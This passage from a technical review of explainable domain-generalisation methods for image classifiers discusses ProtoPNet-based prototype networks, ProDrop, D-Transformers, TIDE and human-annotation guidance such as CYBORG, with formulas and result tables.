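The training loss does not compare attention maps either, because Wang and colleagues thought a direct comparison might lead to overfitting. It combines a classification loss on both the original and the altered image with a term for the spread of the relevance scores. They use the maps afterwards to select and combine versions of the trained parameters for which CLIP's attention is most similar on the two images. Maps that highlight the background in both images would also meet this criterion, although the classification loss discourages them somewhat when the background does not predict the class.

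Wang and colleagues report that SRE generally does better than earlier methods on several datasets. These results are not comparable with the ResNet scores in DomainBed, because CLIP was trained on far more varied images than ImageNet contains. Yu and colleagues' concern about pretraining applies even more here, since CLIP's training data may already include sketches and clip art. Attention maps describe how a layer mixes information, whereas class activation maps divide up a class score. Schmidt notes that researchers disagree about whether attention counts as an explanation at all.

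## Benchmark tests of prototype classifiers

Besides DivCAM, Schmidt developed prototype classifiers, hoping they would improve accuracy on unseen domains and let a person trace each prediction back to examples. For the thesis, Schmidt adapted two existing designs, ProtoPNet and CrossTransformers, and tested the adapted versions in DomainBed.

### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built ProtoPNet to tell 200 species of birds apart. A convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet turns the picture into a 7 × 7 grid, and two small added layers turn each grid position into a vector. These 49 vectors are called patches because each describes one region of the picture. A prototype $p_j$ is a vector of the same length. Each class has ten prototypes, 2,000 in total.

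To find out how strongly a prototype is present in an image, ProtoPNet measures the squared distance $d^2$ between the prototype and each patch, and converts it into a similarity:

$$\text{sim}(d^2) = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite when the distance is zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the similarity is 9.21 for an exact match, 2.40 for $d^2 = 0.1$, 0.69 for $d^2 = 1$ and 0.22 for $d^2 = 4$. One close match therefore counts for more than several loose ones. ProtoPNet then keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities:

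$$g_j(z) = \max_{\tilde{z}\,\in\,\text{patches}(z)} \log\frac{\lVert \tilde{z}-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert \tilde{z}-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

It makes no difference where in the picture the best match occurs, and the other 48 patches do not affect this prototype's score.

The last layer combines the similarities into one score per class. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. If $P_c$ is the set of prototypes of class $c$, the score is

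$$s_c = \sum_{j\in P_c} g_j(z) \;-\; 0.5\sum_{j\notin P_c} g_j(z)$$

Suppose a classifier has two classes, cow and horse, with two prototypes each, and an image's nearest patches lie at squared distances of 0.1 and 1 from the cow prototypes and 4 from both horse prototypes. The cow similarities add up to 3.09 and the horse similarities to 0.45. The score for "cow" is then 3.09 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 2.87 and the score for "horse" is 0.45 − 0.5 × 3.09 = −1.10, which gives "cow" a probability of 98%. The sum also serves as the explanation, since most of the evidence for "cow" came from the first prototype and a viewer can look at the patch that matched it.

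In Chen and colleagues' example of a red-bellied woodpecker, one of the prototypes for the species matched the bird's head with a similarity of 6.50, and another matched its wing with 4.39. A class activation map could have highlighted the same head and wing, but it would not have shown which prototypes they matched.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the last layer stays fixed while the feature extractor and the prototypes learn. The loss is cross-entropy plus a cluster cost and a separation cost, each multiplied by a weight:

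$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{\tilde{z}}\ \lVert \tilde{z}-p_j\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{\tilde{z}}\ \lVert \tilde{z}-p_j\rVert^2$$

In both formulas, $\tilde{z}$ runs over the patches of image $i$. The cluster cost is low when every image has at least one patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation cost is low when every patch is far from all prototypes of other classes.

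The second stage, called projection, replaces each prototype with the feature vector of the nearest patch from any training image of its class. The researchers can then display the prototype by showing that part of the training image. To find the part, they enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of the image and draw the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values.

The third stage trains only the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights of −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues prefer a network that classifies a bird as a woodpecker because it resembles woodpeckers rather than because it doesn't resemble sparrows.

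Moving the prototypes could spoil the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correctly classified image keeps its label if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With $m'$ prototypes per class, the gap has to be at least

$$2m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per class the gap has to exceed 13.9. This is a lot when an excellent match such as the woodpecker's head adds 6.5, and the theorem probably does not cover many of the less certain predictions.

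On pictures cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet scored from 3.5 points lower to 2.9 points higher than the same network without prototypes, depending on the network. However, the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, and cropping had removed most of the background. On uncropped pictures, three of the networks scored about four to six points lower.

Some prototypes represent background. Chen and colleagues noticed that the training patches nearest to such a prototype usually come from several classes, and they use this to remove it automatically. The rule works for sky and leaves, which appear behind many species, but it would miss a false cue tied to a single class. If only cows stand on pasture in the training data, the patches nearest to a grass prototype all come from pictures of cows, so the rule would not remove the prototype.

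### One set of prototypes, or one for each domain

Schmidt's first adaptation puts a single prototype layer on top of the feature extractor and trains it on all source domains together. A cow prototype then has to match patches from photographs, paintings and cartoons, which should favour features common to all three. The two added layers start from random values, and accuracy was competitive only if they trained alone for about the first 100 steps.

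The second adaptation gives each source domain its own prototypes. When the target is PACS sketches, there is one prototype layer for photographs, one for art and one for cartoons. Each layer has its own classifier and is trained only on images from its domain. Sketches belong to none of these domains, so the network has to combine the classifiers' predictions. Schmidt tried weighting the domains equally, and also trained a separate classifier to predict which domain an image resembles and set the weights accordingly. Another version kept all prototypes in one layer but assigned each to a domain. It used only the prototypes of the image's domain during training, but all of them at test time.

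One shared layer consistently outperformed all of these ensembles, although Schmidt gives no figures. This was unexpected, since ensembles of domain-specific models had worked in earlier research. Perhaps separate prototypes remove a useful constraint. A cow prototype trained only on cartoons can rely on thick outlines, which puts less pressure on the feature extractor to represent drawn and photographed cows in the same way. Each separate layer is also trained on only part of the data.

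### Crowded prototypes

The shared layer did better than the ensembles, but Schmidt still found its results unsatisfactory. To find out why, Schmidt measured the distance between every pair of prototypes in the best PACS models. In some of them, one or two prototypes of each class lay far from the rest, and many of the others lay close together. This was clearest when the target domain was sketches or cartoons. The pattern also depended on how the data had been split and on the negative weights in the last layer. Schmidt concluded that these networks rely on a few prototypes per class and that the others receive little training.

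ProtoPNet's losses do little to stop prototypes of the same class from duplicating each other. If a class has ten prototypes, the cluster cost counts only the one nearest to the image, so it can be low even if the other nine are useless. Cross-entropy does not discourage copies either, because ten identical prototypes all match the same patch and the class score counts that match ten times. A classifier with duplicated prototypes is badly prepared for a new domain. For example, if all ten cow prototypes respond to hide texture, none will match a line drawing.

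The diagnosis is plausible but indirect, since the distance between two prototypes does not measure how much either contributes to the predictions. The isolated prototypes also tended to have slightly smaller cosine distances to the others, so they pointed in a similar direction and differed partly in length.

Schmidt's third adaptation, ProDrop (prototype dropping), tries to make the network use the neglected prototypes. It applies the self-challenging idea behind RSC and DivCAM to prototypes. For the training images that the network classifies most confidently, ProDrop ranks the prototypes of the true class by similarity and sets the highest similarities to zero. In the experiments below, it zeroed the similarities of half of the prototypes for a third of the images.

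In the cow example, hiding the better half of the cow prototypes removes the similarity of 2.40 and leaves 0.69. The probability of "cow" falls from 98% to 59%, and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.02 to 0.53. The gradient that pulls the remaining prototype and its nearest patch together becomes about 22 times as strong, which is the intended effect of ProDrop. This effect is weakest for the classes whose prototypes are most crowded. If the two cow prototypes had been near-copies, both at a squared distance of 0.1, the probability would still be 95% after hiding one, because the other supplies the same evidence.

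Schmidt also tried a more direct remedy, a loss that pushes the prototypes of a class apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{intra}} = \sum_{p_i,\,p_j\in P_c}\left(\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert + 1 - \frac{p_i\cdot p_j}{\lVert p_i\rVert\,\lVert p_j\rVert}\right)$$

The sum includes both the ordinary distance and the cosine distance between two prototypes. It has a negative weight in the total loss, so training increases it. Prototypes of different classes may still lie close together, as the head prototypes of two similar birds probably should. The cosine distance cannot exceed 2, whereas the ordinary distance has no upper limit and usually dominates the sum. If the weight is too negative, the prototypes presumably drift away from the images, and accuracy dropped to 72.6% at a weight of −100.

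### ProDrop's results on PACS

Schmidt tested ProDrop on PACS with ResNet-18 and training-domain validation, using several values for the negative weight that ProtoPNet sets to −0.5. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for training without the spreading loss.

| Negative weight | Without hiding | With hiding | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 80.0 | 81.0 | +1.0 |
| −0.1 | 80.7 | 81.0 | +0.3 |
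| −0.2 | 78.7 | 80.8 | +2.1 |
| −0.3 | 80.8 | 80.7 | −0.1 |
| −0.4 | 80.8 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| −0.5 | 80.3 | 79.8 | −0.5 |
| −1.0 | 78.9 | 81.5 | +2.6 |
| −2.0 | 80.0 | 80.9 | +0.9 |

At a weight of −1.0, hiding prototypes raised accuracy from 78.9% to 81.5%. At −0.5, the value ProtoPNet uses, hiding them lowered accuracy slightly. The average gain over the eight weights was 0.75 points, and the two largest gains came at the two weights where the network without hiding did worst. At −1.0, most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 68.6% to 77.0%. That 68.6% is the lowest sketch score in the comparison, so the baseline may have been low by chance.

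Some algebra supports this suspicion. Let $w$ be the negative weight, $S_c$ the sum of the similarities to the prototypes of class $c$, and $T$ the sum over all prototypes. Then

$$s_c = S_c + w\,(T - S_c) = (1-w)\,S_c + wT$$

The term $wT$ is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. As long as the last layer keeps these values, the negative weight only multiplies the scores by $1-w$. Changing the weight from −0.1 to −0.2 changes this factor from 1.1 to 1.2, which should hardly matter. Yet accuracy without hiding fell from 80.7% to 78.7%, which Schmidt calls "very surprising". The most likely explanation is chance in the search for settings, which tries only 20 random combinations. If so, the gain of 2.6 points at a single weight is weak evidence, and the average gain of 0.75 points is a better estimate of the effect of hiding prototypes.

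The spreading loss raised the best accuracy to 82.1%, with a negative weight of −1.0 in the last layer and a loss weight of −0.5. Schmidt tried thirteen loss weights in combination with hiding, and this was the highest result. The ten weights between −0.1 and −2.0 gave an average accuracy of 81.45%, almost the same as the 81.5% for hiding without the loss. Without hiding, the loss raised accuracy to about 81%, but again from the low baseline of 78.9%.

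Schmidt acknowledges that adding the loss to hiding brings no consistent benefit, and suggests that hiding already spaces the prototypes almost as well as possible. This does not fit the earlier statement in the thesis that hiding improved the distances only marginally. If the distances barely changed, better spacing is unlikely to explain any gain in accuracy.

ProDrop's score of 82.1% equals that of DivCAM-S with the same network, and Schmidt picked both versions by their accuracy on the target domains. None of the ResNet-18 tests in DomainBed includes ordinary training (ERM), so they cannot show whether ProDrop improves on it. With ResNet-50, for which DomainBed has a full set of baselines, ProDrop did not generalise well enough to compete with the other methods. Schmidt gives no scores for this result and leaves its cause to future work.

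### D-Transformers

D-Transformers uses a set of labelled training images, called the support set, to build new prototypes for every image it classifies instead of storing them. Schmidt adapted it from CrossTransformers, which Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman designed for learning new classes from a few examples. Averaging a class's support images into one prototype discards all information about where things are in the image. CrossTransformers keeps this information by making a separate prototype for each position.

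Suppose that the network has to score the class "cow" for a new image. It takes a support set of cow pictures from each source domain. Three learned linear maps turn patches into vectors: queries $q$ for the new image, keys $k$ for the support images, and values for both. Let $q_u$ be the query at position $u$ of the new image and $k^{\xi}_{i,m}$ the key at position $m$ of support image $i$ from domain $\xi$. Their dot product measures how well the two patches match, and a softmax over all patches of all cow pictures in that domain turns the matches into attention weights:

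$$a^{\xi}_{i,m,u} = \frac{\exp\big(k^{\xi}_{i,m}\cdot q_u/\sqrt{D}\big)}{\sum_{i',m'}\exp\big(k^{\xi}_{i',m'}\cdot q_u/\sqrt{D}\big)}$$

Here $D$ is the length of the key and query vectors. The prototype for position $u$ is the weighted average of the support values $v$:

$$p^{\xi}_{u} = \sum_{i,m} a^{\xi}_{i,m,u}\, v^{\xi}_{i,m}$$

If position $u$ shows an ear, and the support set consisted of only one ear patch and one grass patch with scaled matches of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The prototype for this position would be mostly ear. The network then compares each prototype with the new image's own value $v_u$ at the same position, averages over the $HW$ positions and adds up the domains:

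$$s_{\text{cow}} = \sum_{\xi}\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u} p^{\xi}_{u}\cdot v_u$$

It repeats this for every class. The original method measured squared distances in this last step, but Schmidt found them numerically unstable and used dot products instead.

Schmidt ran D-Transformers with ResNet-50 on three of the five datasets. The table compares its results with those of ERM, in per cent, and lists the four camera locations of Terra Incognita separately.

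| Target | ERM, training-domain | D-Transformers, training-domain | ERM, oracle | D-Transformers, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 86.7 | 86.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 42.9 | 53.0 | 52.4 |
| – Location 100 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| – Location 38 | 42.1 | 29.4 | 49.3 | 51.1 |
| – Location 43 | 56.9 | 53.9 | 60.1 | 56.5 |
| – Location 46 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 43.2 | 42.2 |

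With training-domain validation, D-Transformers gains 1.2 points over ERM on VLCS but loses 1.3 on PACS and 3.2 on Terra Incognita. Its VLCS score is second only to CORAL's 78.8%. Most of the VLCS gain comes from PASCAL VOC, where accuracy rises from 74.6% to 79.2%. With oracle validation, D-Transformers and ERM both score 74.0% on that domain. On PACS, D-Transformers does better than ERM on art but loses 2.6 points on cartoons and 4.2 on sketches, although matching parts of objects across styles might have been expected to help most with drawings.

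The benchmark tests leave out Office-Home and DomainNet because Schmidt lacked the computing power. With 345 classes and five source domains, DomainNet has 1,725 combinations of class and domain, each of which needs support images. Schmidt expects D-Transformers to do at least as well as other methods on these two datasets, but has no results to confirm this.

### Is the feature grid too coarse?

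Schmidt suggests that the weak results on Terra Incognita come from the 7 × 7 feature grid. The camera-trap images often show only part of an animal, or an animal far away, and the network may be unable to form useful prototypes from so few positions. In an image 224 pixels wide, each position corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels, so a distant coyote may fill only one or two positions and share them with the bushes around it. Doersch et al. used a 14 × 14 grid, but Schmidt kept the coarser one so that the scores would be comparable with the published DomainBed baselines.

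The scores by location do not fit this idea well, though it is reasonable. D-Transformers scored 12.7 points below ERM at location 38 and 3.9 points above it at location 100. At location 38, it reached 51.1% under the oracle rule, the highest score of the sixteen methods Schmidt compares, but its 29.4% with training-domain validation was the lowest. The feature grid was the same in both cases and only the choice among the trained models differed, so a large part of the loss seems to come from source data that was a poor guide to which model would work at this camera.

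ERM also uses a seven-by-seven grid and averages over all its positions, so the coarse grid can explain a deficit only if it harms prototypes more than it harms an ordinary classifier. It may well do so, but testing this would require running both methods with the finer grid, and Schmidt notes that it is unclear how much the other algorithms would gain from it.

Schmidt gives the same explanation for why several prototype methods failed to carry over from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, but it cannot be sufficient here because both networks produce a seven-by-seven grid. Some prototype methods also did well with the larger network. D-Transformers improved from 79.9% to 84.2% on PACS, a larger gain than that of DivCAM-S, which rose from 82.1% to 85.4%.

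### Prototypes to look at, and averages that only classify

Researchers use "prototype" in two senses. *ProtoSSL*, by Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026), distinguishes networks such as ProtoPNet, which tie each prototype to a real training example, from classifiers whose prototypes are only central points in feature space. The central points also produce predictions, often to improve robustness to distribution shift, but their designers do not intend them as explanations. Song and colleagues' own method belongs to the first group, and they tested it on heart recordings and audio, not on images from unseen domains.

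A short calculation shows how little a class average explains. Let $\mu_c$ be the average feature vector of class $c$. The squared distance from an image's features $z$ to this average is

$$\lVert z-\mu_c\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_c\cdot z + \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$$

Because $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, choosing the nearest average is the same as choosing the highest value of $2\,\mu_c\cdot z - \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2$, which is a linear classifier with weights set by the class averages. It may generalise better or worse than a trained last layer, but it is no easier to understand. The average of cows on pastures and cows in barns also does not correspond to any actual picture. A researcher could display the training image nearest to the average, but the classifier did not compare anything with that image.

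ProDrop, as tested, falls between the two kinds. Like ProtoPNet, it compares parts of an image with learned points, but the training procedure Schmidt lists has no projection step, so a prototype need not match a real patch. Schmidt says the work concentrated on accuracy and leaves displaying the prototypes to later research. D-Transformers uses real support images, and a viewer could look at the patches with the largest attention weights. But its prototypes change with every new image, so there is no fixed list to check for false cues before using the network.

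In a more recent method for CLIP, by Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization*, the prototypes are plain averages. CLIP's own weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only small sets of extra input vectors, called prompts. One set of visual prompts makes the image features as similar as possible across domains. Another set keeps the information that separates the domains. After training, Cheng and colleagues use this second set to compute the average features of each class in each source domain:

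$$C_{m,k} = \frac{1}{N_{m,k}}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{domain } m,\ \text{class } k} f_s(x)$$

Here $f_s$ is the image encoder with the second set of prompts, and $N_{m,k}$ is the number of images of class $k$ in domain $m$. A new image's similarity to these averages determines how much each source domain's prediction counts. The final answer combines these weighted predictions with the prediction from the features the domains share.

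Cheng and colleagues reason that an unseen domain may resemble some source domains more than others. They measured distances between the domains in DomainNet and found that quickdraw doodles are closer to sketches and clip art than to infographics, so a classifier for doodles should give more weight to what it learned from sketches. Schmidt tried the same idea by using a domain classifier to weight the ensemble of prototype layers, but this failed. One difference is that Cheng and colleagues keep a classifier for all domains and add the domain-specific predictions to it, whereas most of the earlier ensembles made every prediction through prototypes trained on a single domain. Their averages also need no training, so the network cannot learn to rely on only some of them, as it did with Schmidt's learned prototypes.

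Cheng and colleagues report that their complete method outperforms earlier ones on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, DomainNet and Terra Incognita. The method also uses class descriptions written by GPT-3 and training on artificially altered styles, so the comparison does not isolate the prototypes' contribution. Like other CLIP results, these are not comparable with the ResNet-50 scores above. The prototypes are averages used only to improve accuracy, so a gain from them would not be evidence that explanations help.

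Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-Layer Concepts*, use prototypes to make prompts understandable. In ordinary prompt tuning, the extra vectors have no meaning that a person could read. Their method, IVPT, instead computes each prompt from a region of the image. It learns a set of concept prototypes, which compete for the patches. If $e_{ij}$ is the patch at position $(i,j)$ and $q_k$ is concept $k$, the share of the patch that goes to the concept is

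$$a_{k,ij} = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert e_{ij}-q_k\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{l}\exp\big(-\lVert e_{ij}-q_l\rVert^2\big)} + b_{k,ij}$$

where $b_{k,ij}$ is a learned adjustment for the position. Each patch joins the concept with the highest value, and the weighted average of the patches in a concept's region becomes the prompt. IVPT does this at several layers of the network, with many fine concepts in the early layers and fewer, broader ones later. At the end, every concept gives its own score for each class, and the network averages them. A viewer can see which region a concept covers and how strongly that region supports the predicted class.

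Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these concepts do not belong to particular classes, so a single "wing" concept can serve for all birds. This makes classes easier to compare, but may make the model harder to interpret. Song and colleagues cite a user study in which people found ProtoPool, a prototype network that shares prototypes between classes, significantly harder to interpret than ProtoPNet.

IVPT's main tests use pathology images and closely related categories, such as species. Wang and colleagues report that it is more accurate and interpretable on them than other prompt-tuning and interpretable methods. Unlike DomainBed, these tests do not hold out a whole domain. Highlighting a concept's region in photographs from different collections, such as the four in VLCS, could show whether the "wing" concept still marks wings when the source of the images changes, but not whether the classifier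 gets more of those images right.

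## Training with human annotations, tested on new domains and hospitals

Neither DivCAM nor ACVC uses the animal's location, so neither can distinguish a cow from its pasture. Annotations can supply that location. If someone has outlined the cow, training can push the network to base its prediction on evidence inside the outline.

### Correcting the map with object outlines

In *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to tell computer graphics from photographs, to see what separates one domain from another. They then drew heat maps of the evidence for each answer. In their examples, the evidence for a picture's own domain lay in the background, which was plain white in the graphics and busy in the photographs. The evidence for the other domain lay on the object. This suggested to them that a classifier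 relying on the object should transfer better.

They trained a ResNet-50 on the photographs in COCO, which come with outlines of the objects. In every fifth epoch, each training image goes through three steps:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM map of the true class after the network's last block, and find its peak.
2. If the peak lies on the object, make a mask that keeps every position where the map is above zero. If it lies elsewhere, use the object's outline as the mask, shrunk to the size of the feature grid.
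3. Multiply the features by the mask, compute the loss and update the weights.

The other epochs use ordinary training, so the masks apply in ten of the 50 epochs. At test time there are no masks.

Suppose a skateboard fills the top-left position of a two-by-two grid and the rest is street. The rule treats these two heat maps differently:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \text{mask} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \text{mask} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

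The first map peaks on the skateboard, and the mask keeps both the skateboard and a patch of street that contributed a little. The second map peaks on the street, and the mask removes everything except the skateboard. The method therefore corrects only the worst cases and leaves some context. With the first map, DivCAM would instead hide the skateboard.

The COCO training set had about 25,000 images in ten classes. Zunino and colleagues tested the network on the same classes in six unseen domains: computer graphics, clip art, infographics, paintings, quickdraw doodles and sketches. They averaged accuracy over the last four epochs of three runs. The guided network was more accurate than the ordinarily trained one in all six domains, with an average relative improvement of 2.56%. Its accuracy averaged 51.3%, so the gain is roughly 1.3 percentage points. On COCO validation images, the guided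 network reached 62.04% and the ordinary one 61.87%, so guidance did not reduce accuracy on the source domain. Zunino and colleagues saw a similar pattern after training on about 11,000 images from PASCAL VOC, and guidance also helped when they combined it with changes to the images' colours and contrast.

The gain is small enough for the choice of settings to matter. Applying the mask after the first, second, third or fourth block of the network gave average target accuracies of 51.1%, 50.7%, 50.4% and 51.3%. Applying it every five, ten or fifteen epochs gave 51.3%, 50.6% and 50.8%. Zunino and colleagues used the best block and interval in their main comparison, and the accuracies they report for this choice come from the target domains, which makes it oracle validation. The ordinary network had no comparable settings to tune.

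The choice of layer for the mask also made surprisingly little difference. A mask after the first block removes the street before later layers can process it. By the last block, each position has taken in information from a wide area, so a mask there removes much less of the background's influence. If the gain came from cutting out the background, the early mask should have helped more, unless its sharp edges did harm.

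### What the crowd workers compared

Zunino and colleagues also asked people which network's heat maps better explained its answers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw a photograph with two maps in random order and chose the map that better explained the presence of the named object. Ten workers judged each of 1,321 images. The vote was tied for 225 images, and most workers preferred the guided network's map for 887 of the remaining 1,096, or 81%.

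However, these 1,321 images were only those, out of roughly 16,000 validation images, on which the guided network's map had already done better in an automated test of whether the map's peak falls on the object. The study therefore shows that people usually prefer the guided network's map when it has done better in this test, but not how often they would prefer it overall. The workers also had no way of knowing what either network had computed, so they could judge whether a map looked plausible but not whether it was faithful to that computation.

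### TIDE: marking parts of objects without annotators

*TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) uses annotations that mark parts of an object, called concepts, such as whiskers or a beak. Generative models produce these annotations, so nobody has to draw them. They are finer than an outline of a whole object such as a cow, which does not show which parts will still be recognisable in a drawing.

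GPT-3.5, a language model, first lists distinctive parts for each class. The prompt, which appears in the appendix to an earlier version, *TIDE* (2024), limits the list to features that do not depend on the domain or relate to the environment. For cats, GPT-3.5 listed whiskers, eyes and ears. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then makes one picture per class from a caption that names these parts. Its internal attention maps show which pixels belong to which word. Finally, the procedure compares the generator's features for each pixel of this picture with those of the real training images to transfer the regions for "whiskers" or "ears" to every photograph of a cat.

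Agarwal and colleagues keep only the concepts that an ordinary classifier relies on. They train a ResNet-18 on the source domain, measure how far its Grad-CAM maps overlap with each concept's region, and drop concepts whose average overlap is below a threshold. This step could work against the method's purpose. If the ordinary classifier recognises cows mainly by the pasture, its maps will overlap little with the horns, and the filter may remove the concept that the network most needs to learn.

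TIDE trains one network to predict both the class and its concepts, using two additional losses. Let $S^k_x$ be the Grad-CAM map for concept $k$ on image $x$, $G^k_x$ the region from the annotation, and $K_c$ the set of concepts for class $c$. The alignment loss is the average squared difference between map and region:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSA}} = \frac{1}{|K_c|}\sum_{k\in K_c}\lVert S^k_x - G^k_x\rVert_2^2$$

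The contrastive loss works on features. For each concept, TIDE adds up the network's features inside the annotated region to get a vector $f^k_x$. It does the same for an altered copy $x^+$ of the image and for an image $x^-$ that shows a different concept $k'$. With $d$ as the distance between two vectors and a margin $\alpha$ of 1, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LCC}} = \max\big(0,\; d(f^k_x, f^k_{x^+}) - d(f^k_x, f^{k'}_{x^-}) + \alpha\big)$$

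If a cat's ears are at a distance of 0.4 from the ears in the altered copy and 0.9 from a guitar's strings, the loss is 0.5. It reaches zero once the distance to the strings is at least 1 greater than the distance to the altered ears. The altered copies have fewer colours, are blurred or show only edges, so the network learns to represent an ear similarly in a photograph and in something close to a line drawing.

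### TIDE's correction at test time

After training, TIDE stores the average feature vector of each concept, called its signature. When the network classifies a new image as a guitar, TIDE computes the features in the regions that the network highlights for "strings" and "knobs" and compares them with the signatures of those concepts. If the cosine distance is above 0.1, TIDE treats the prediction as suspect, hides the region that supported "guitar" and classifies the image again. It repeats this, hiding more of the image each time, until the concepts of the predicted class match their signatures or ten rounds have passed. If they never match, TIDE keeps the first prediction.

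Agarwal and colleagues trained a network on the photographs in PACS and tested it on the sketches, where TIDE's correction raised accuracy from 74.79% to 82.29%. TIDE accepted 72.2% of the predictions without correction, and 93.8% of these were right. Of the other 27.8%, 52.5% were right after correction. It follows that only about a quarter of these suspect predictions had been right beforehand, so the check is good at finding errors, and the repeated masking fixes a fair number of them.

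Some errors pass the check because the image seems to contain concepts from the wrong class. In one example from the appendix, the network classified a sketch of an elephant as a guitar, matching the lines on the trunk to strings and the dot-like eyes to knobs. In another, it classified a cartoon house with eyes and lips as a person.

### How much of TIDE's gain comes from the maps

Agarwal and colleagues trained on one domain at a time, tested on the other three, and averaged over the four possible sources. All results are for ResNet-18, in per cent:

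| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 49.35 | 71.87 | 80.02 |
| VLCS | 59.06 | 63.71 | 77.08 |
| Office-Home | 53.96 | 57.85 | 74.01 |
| DomainNet (40 classes) | 68.20 | 73.30 | 82.14 |

These gains are far larger than any in the DomainBed comparisons, although training on a single domain leaves much more room for improvement. The VLCS results are especially relevant because its domains differ mainly in background and viewpoint. The published averages contain small errors. The runner-up's four scores average 71.1% on PACS and 57.4% on Office-Home, so TIDE's lead is slightly larger than stated.

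On PACS, Agarwal and colleagues added the components one after another:

| Components | PACS average |
|---|---|
| Class labels | 49.35 |
| + concept labels | 49.71 |
| + alignment loss on the maps | 49.93 |
| + contrastive loss | 73.67 |
| + correction at test time | 80.02 |

The alignment loss, which trains the explanation directly, added 0.2 points. One reason for the small gain may be that the loss shapes only the concept maps, so the class prediction, which shares the same features, can still use the background. Agarwal and colleagues still consider the loss necessary because the test-time correction depends on accurate concept maps, but they do not report results for the complete method without it.

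The contrastive loss, which uses both the annotated regions and the altered copies, added 23.7 points. Some of that gain may come from the altered copies rather than the annotations, since altered images can help a great deal without any annotation, as the corruptions in ACVC did. Applying the contrastive loss to the same altered copies with features from the whole image could separate the two effects, but none of the five rows includes this test.

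TIDE's annotations also contain knowledge from outside the source domain. Agarwal and colleagues want to avoid features such as fur, which is visible in photographs of cats but less likely to appear in sketches. The image generator was trained on pictures in many styles. Yu and colleagues' concern about pretraining therefore applies to the annotations as well as to the network.

Zunino and colleagues needed a human-drawn outline for each of about 25,000 images and gained 1.3 points. TIDE needs only one generated picture per class, with no human drawing, and gained between 14 and 31 points over ordinary training. However, the datasets and networks differ, and most of TIDE's gain on PACS came from components that Zunino and colleagues' method does not have. The two methods' gains from correcting heat maps are much closer.

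### Marks from people who spotted fake faces

A loss on heat maps seems to have been more effective in a study of computer-generated faces. In *CYBORG*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) wanted a detector that recognises fakes from image generators it was not trained on. They showed 1,000 pairs of faces, each with one real and one fake, to 363 people recruited online. The viewers decided which was which and marked the regions that supported their decision. Boyd and colleagues discarded the marks of viewers who answered wrongly and averaged the rest into one map per image, which left 1,821 training images.

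Their loss adds the squared difference between the human map and the network's class activation map to the usual cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\lVert s^{\text{human}} - s^{\text{model}}\rVert^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\log p(y)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the correct class, and $\alpha = 0.5$ gives both parts equal weight. They used the original CAM because it needs only the forward pass, whereas Grad-CAM needs an extra gradient computation at every step. Unlike TIDE's alignment loss, this loss acts on the map of the class the network has to predict.

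The test set contained 100,000 real faces and 600,000 fakes from six generators. Five of the generators were new, but the sixth, StyleGAN2, had also produced some of the training fakes, although Boyd and colleagues describe all six as unseen. They trained four kinds of network ten times each and chose the final weights using held-out images from the training sources. They compared the networks by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real face. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. All four networks had a higher AUC when trained with the human maps than without them.

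Two further comparisons help explain the gain. First, ordinary training on seven times as many images did not match it, and two of the four networks did worse with the additional data. The new images came from the same sources as the old ones, so the networks could learn little from them about other generators. Fakes from a third generator would have been a harder test of the human annotations' value. Second, Boyd and colleagues replaced the human maps with face outlines from automatic software. Networks guided by these outlines generalised less well than those guided by the human maps. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the network's attention on the face, and the rest from the particular places people marked.

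When Boyd and colleagues added their loss to an existing detector of generated images, its AUC rose from 0.554 to 0.591 (standard deviation 0.03 for each), but the detector was still weak. The annotators were not experts, and their average accuracy was 69.2%.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

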